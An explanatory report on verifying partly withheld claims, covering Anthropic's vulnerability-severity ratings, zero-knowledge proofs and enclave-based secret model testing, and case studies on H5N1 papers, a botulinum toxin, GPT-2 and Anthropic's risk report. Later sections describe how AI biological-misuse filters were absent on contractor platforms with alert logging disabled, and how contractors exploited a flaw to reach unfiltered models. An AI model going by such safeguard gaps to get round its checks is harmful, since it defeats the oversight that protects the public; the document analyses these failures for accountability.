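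Anthropic's original claim held up least well on severity. In April, it said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, but admitted it could not be certain of the ratings. Its reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May 22, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings.

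Maintainers were stricter still. Help Net Security looked at 27 early findings with public identifiers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating. In one case the maintainers rated the finding "low" because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude has no access to. This is a fair explanation, but users of the software need the rating that takes those rules into account.

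Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic refused to release details and said "trust us". The ledger partly addresses this complaint because readers can check each revealed report against its hash. It provides no evidence about the thousands of entries that remain closed.

### Proving that a secret calculation works

Unlike a commitment, a zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

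Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are the same colour. Ben shows her one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers in a row, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

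Modern versions apply the same idea to computer programs. A developer runs a public program on a secret input and produces a short proof that the program gave a certain answer. Readers can check the proof without seeing the input.

In March 2026, Google used this method to support its researchers' estimate that a future quantum computer could break the 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies with at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units) and 90 million basic operations of one type. The researchers did not publish the circuit, the sequence of quantum operations that such an attack would use. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argues that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves be an attack, because they could scare people into losing trust in a currency. The proof was meant to support the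 estimate without revealing the circuit. SecurityWeek reports that Google developed this approach in coordination with the US government.

Symbolic Software (2026) describes what the proof covers. Google has a circuit of the claimed size, and the circuit correctly adds points on the curve for 9,024 test inputs. Point addition is the step that the attack repeats many times. The proof works roughly as follows:

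1. The program takes the secret circuit as its input and checks its size.
2. It chooses the test inputs by a hash calculation that depends on the circuit, so Google cannot simply pick cases that the circuit handles well.
3. It simulates the circuit on all 9,024 inputs and checks every answer.
4. Google publishes a proof that the program ran correctly and that the circuit passed.

A sample of this size rules out a badly faulty circuit but not one with rare errors. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have less than one chance in 10³⁹ of passing. One that was wrong on 0.1% would have about one chance in 8,000 (0.999⁹⁰²⁴), and Google could in theory have tried slightly different circuits until one passed.

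The proof also leaves much of the public claim unproven. Google concluded that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes, but that estimate depends on assumptions about how fast future machines will run and how well they will correct their errors. Readers have to judge those assumptions as they would in any other paper.

The program that does the checking can also contain mistakes. Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited several bugs in Google's code and had not made a quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the code, and Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected. Before the fix, though, anyone who accepted a valid proof as conclusive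 could have believed in a circuit that did not exist. Trail of Bits could find the bugs because the code was public, which is a strong reason to publish the checking program even when the input has to stay secret.

By June, other researchers had reproduced and improved on Google's secret circuit, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, who co-wrote Google's paper, wrote that he and his colleagues had not expected the proofs to last the year. These circuits share components such as adders and multipliers with many others, so keeping one design secret would also require hiding improvements to those components. Google's proof may also have encouraged the search by showing competitors that a circuit of a particular size existed. A zero-knowledge proof still creates this attention hazard, even though it hides the method.

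### Why uplift is different

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a program can check. Google's claim qualifies because two points on a curve have exactly one correct sum. A developer could also prove that it had a file that crashes particular software, since a computer can open the file and detect the crash. But the developer would usually have to name the software, which would show attackers where to look. Hashes therefore suit unpatched flaws better in this respect, although they prove less.

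No program can calculate biological uplift, because measuring it takes human participants and expert judges. A developer could prove that it had averaged the experts' scores correctly, but the proof would be equally valid if the developer had invented the participants.

The result of a multiple-choice test is easier to prove, because a program can compare a model's answers with a key. A developer could in principle prove that a particular model had scored 80% on a hidden set of questions. For a large model, producing the proof would take far more computing than running the test. A biologist would still have to confirm that the key was right.

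### A secret test inside secure hardware

Secure hardware offers a cheaper way to run such a test. Some processors can create a protected area, often called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A developer that wants to keep its model secret and a tester that wants to keep its questions secret could use one as follows:

1. They agree on a program that asks the questions, grades the answers and releases only the score. Both inspect its code.
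2. The enclave loads the program. The processor computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signed hash against the program it approved, and then sends its secret in encrypted form, so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, along with hashes that identify the model and the questions.

The signed hash, which engineers call an attestation, identifies the code a chip has loaded, but it does not replace a reviewer's opinion of the test.

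Researchers at the University of Cambridge described a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). They used it to run typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. This shows that the method can work, but testing a leading commercial model would be harder and more expensive, because such a model usually runs on many chips at once and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Tests in which the model uses outside tools are harder still, since every connection out of the enclave is a possible leak.

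The method also moves trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Someone with those keys could fake the signed hash. A developer housing the machine might be able to read the questions or invent a score, and the model's weights would be at risk if the tester housed it. A third party that both sides trust would therefore be a better host.

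Releasing only the score has disadvantages too. A tester who could run many one-question tests would learn how the model scored on each question, so the two sides have to limit the number of runs. Nobody can check the answers for mistakes afterwards, either. An enclave that printed only a number could have hidden the faulty tool calls that Anthropic found in its tests of Opus 4.8. The two sides could let a cleared reviewer read a sample of the answers, but they would then have to trust a person again.

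Even a flawless system would prove only the statement its designers wrote down. Suppose OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra in an enclave and proved that it scored 55.78% on SecureBio's 322 virology questions. Readers would no longer need to trust OpenAI's grading, but they would still have to judge whether OpenAI had drawn out the model's best performance and whether someone who can answer those questions is any closer to building a weapon.

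## Cases in which a partly published claim was later tested

Outsiders sometimes get to test a claim months or years after first reading it, because other researchers repeat the work, someone releases the missing details, or the people who made the claim find a mistake in it. This has happened with two papers on bird flu, a report of a new botulinum toxin, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and one of Anthropic's risk ratings.

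### The H5N1 influenza papers

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Each team had produced an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread through the air between mammals.

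In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It wanted governments to know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but it feared that a malicious reader could use the full papers to make a virus that could cause one. The board set out its concerns in *Science* on January 31, 2012, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013). Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

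The board's plan needed a separate way to share the withheld details with health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. These officials might need the details to recognise a dangerous change in a virus from a local farm, for example. Someone would have to decide which officials qualified, send them the details and stop the details from spreading further. No such system existed, and nobody managed to set one up in time. Many of the difficulties were legal. For instance, the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*.

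At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented more unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not been lethal to the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority argued that the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. It had also seen new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance, and it worried that other countries would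 cooperate less if they thought the United States was withholding information they needed.

Both sides had read the same paper but disagreed about what the viruses could do. The majority thought none appeared both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought some were, because the altered viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain, which is known to be highly dangerous to people. They also doubted publication would help much, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths, and officials watching for the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones.

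All 18 board members agreed on the critical need for a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them. The board had given advice that depended on such a system three months earlier, and it was still asking the government to create one.

The US health secretary accepted the recommendations on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board advised against printing the details.

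The board changed its mind partly because its first decision was based on incomplete information. But it had also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reversal was due to the revised papers.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the papers, but this is very weak evidence that publishing them was safe. If publication had doubled the yearly chance of a deliberate flu attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attack in the following 14 years would have fallen only from 98.6% to 97.2%. For the same reason, the absence of an attack during the six-month delay does not show that the delay protected anyone.

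### A toxin without its gene sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about bacteria from an infant with botulism. Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and their colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported that the bacteria made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. It was the first new type found in about 40 years, and none of the standard antitoxins they tried neutralised it.

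The papers described the discovery but left out the sequence of the toxin gene. The journal would normally have expected Arnon's group to put the sequence in a public database. It made an exception after the group had consulted several US government agencies, because someone with the sequence might have been able to produce a toxin that doctors could not treat. The group planned to release the sequence once someone had shown that an existing or new antitoxin worked against the toxin.

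This condition was partly circular, because the sequence was one of the best clues to which antitoxin might work. An antitoxin binds to particular parts of a toxin, so it may also work against another toxin that shares them. A specialist who compared the new gene with the known ones would have seen that it resembled a combination of types F and A, which was a good reason to look again at the type A antitoxin. Without the sequence, other laboratories had to obtain and sequence the bacteria themselves or accept the claim on trust.

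By the end of 2014, a group led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration had published the bacteria's genome and described the toxin as a mosaic of types F and A. In 2015, Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the existing type A antitoxin neutralised it.

The correction took less than two years, but nobody can say exactly how much sooner it would have come if the sequence had been public. A sequence can suggest which antitoxin might work, but only testing can confirm it. The bacteria also made a second, already known toxin, which complicated the tests.

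In the meantime, the public had the most alarming part of the finding, that a toxin existed with no treatment, but not the part that would have led specialists to question it. This was a poor way to divide the information, because it created an attention hazard and left emergency planners with no quick way to find out that they already had a treatment. A malicious reader could learn from the published claim that these bacteria were worth looking for.

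An effective antitoxin had existed all along, so the danger that justified withholding the sequence was smaller than the researchers believed. Their caution was still reasonable given their own test results. Withholding the sequence may have kept it from someone who would have misused it, though no evidence of such a person has emerged.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI published a paper with the model's benchmark scores, along with some samples of its writing and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate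 spam and phishing. OpenAI said it was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment.

Readers could not tell how typical OpenAI's published samples were, though the company disclosed that the best-known one, a news story about talking unicorns, had taken ten tries.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and let several universities study the full model privately. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, which was already public. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. When it did so in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

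OpenAI's observation can't establish that the original fear was exaggerated. For most of those nine months, the public could only use the smaller versions, so we would also expect a lack of misuse if withholding the full model had worked. Misuse would have been hard to spot too. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but few people who receive a suspicious email run it through a detector. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

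The lack of misuse also does not show that the delay prevented harm. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had built by following OpenAI's published description. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. Anyone could then download a very similar model more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A well-funded group could presumably have trained one even earlier without telling anyone.

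Outsiders eventually confirmed the claim about GPT-2's ability by using the model and reading its output. They could not test the prediction about misuse in the same way, because OpenAI could not both release and withhold the model to compare the results.

### Anthropic's rating and the contractor platforms

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied heavily on Anthropic's real-time filters, but Anthropic disclosed that some users were exempt from them. A life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, US officials with security clearances could use a separate government version, and a few hundred other people were also exempt. Anthropic said it vetted exempt users manually. It thought an attacker was unlikely to get help by exploiting an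 exemption, but did not rule this out.

The developer withheld some details about exemptions, ways around the filters and its search for stolen access keys. It also removed one of the eight routes it thought an attacker might use to get help, and a whole subsection on its protections. It marked these gaps and gave public safety as the reason for most of them.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in the filters, which had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reported that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

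Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of anything they would have flagged, so the people who review such alerts received none.

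According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), Anthropic found the gap after publishing the February report. In August, it admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic therefore seems not to have known about the problem when it wrote the report, and publishing every redacted passage might not have revealed it to readers.

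In February, Anthropic explained that it regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the filters blocked the same content on each. It did not mention the contractor platforms. A very attentive reader might have asked about them, but an outsider had no particular reason to suspect them and could not have inspected them. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could have listed every route to a model and tested the filters on each. METR (2026) did not review the part of the report about these filters.

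### What the search for misuse could find

Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the users had written on the platforms during those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

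This is fairly good evidence that misuse was not widespread, but weaker evidence that there was none. Anthropic had said that a red-teaming job would have suited an attacker, since the work involves asking for dangerous information. An attacker's transcripts could therefore have been among those that staff only sampled. If four of the 378 had been real attempts and staff had drawn their 30 from that group, they would have missed all four about 72% of the time. They would also have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the search as covering retained transcripts, so the search could not have found misuse in transcripts that had not been kept.

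Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes a non-expert would need help over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. In February, it had admitted that it could not be confident about this, since someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. thezvi thinks even one conversation could substantially help an attacker who was stuck on a particular problem.

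Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low but not negligible" and said that the February rating should also have been low. It had found no clear evidence of harm, but it had less reason to trust its controls. It wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

A separate incident on the contractor platforms supports that worry. Contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to other models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

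The disclosure does not show that Anthropic's controls are worse than other developers'. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards, and readers can't tell whether the others had no such failures, had not looked for them or had not disclosed them. Anthropic said it published its account partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Further corrections are possible, since Anthropic redacted parts of the August report as well.

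### Who did the checking

| Case | What readers could not see | Who tested the claim | Time from the first decision or publication | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | The details needed to repeat the work | The same advisory board, with revised papers and private briefings | Three months to the reversal; six to full publication | By 12 to 6, the board no longer thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to publish |
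| Type H toxin | The gene sequence | Other government laboratories | Less than two years | An existing antitoxin worked |
| GPT-2 | The full model, its training data and code | University partners, and then anyone who used the model | Nine months to full release | The text was convincing; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| Anthropic's rating | Some details of exemptions and attacks, and a gap unknown to the report's authors | Anthropic | Six months | The risk was low rather than very low |

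Outsiders corrected or confirmed a claim only when they had access to what it was about. The toxin researchers needed the bacteria, and people assessing GPT-2 needed the model. Software maintainers could confirm many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found because Anthropic sent them the reports. An outsider would have needed access to the contractor platforms to check Anthropic's biological rating.

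The vote on Fouchier's paper shows that people with full access did not always agree. But they could see that the dispute was about how dangerous the altered viruses were, which would have been hard to tell from a redacted paper.

Nobody can point to an attack that withholding prevented in any of the four cases. It may have prevented some, since someone who gives up for lack of a detail rarely leaves a record of it. The harms of withholding are easier to see. In the toxin case, specialists went without a useful clue for more than a year, and in the H5N1 case, health officials waited months for details that most of the board came to think they could use. A count of known harms and benefits would therefore make withholding look worse than it is.
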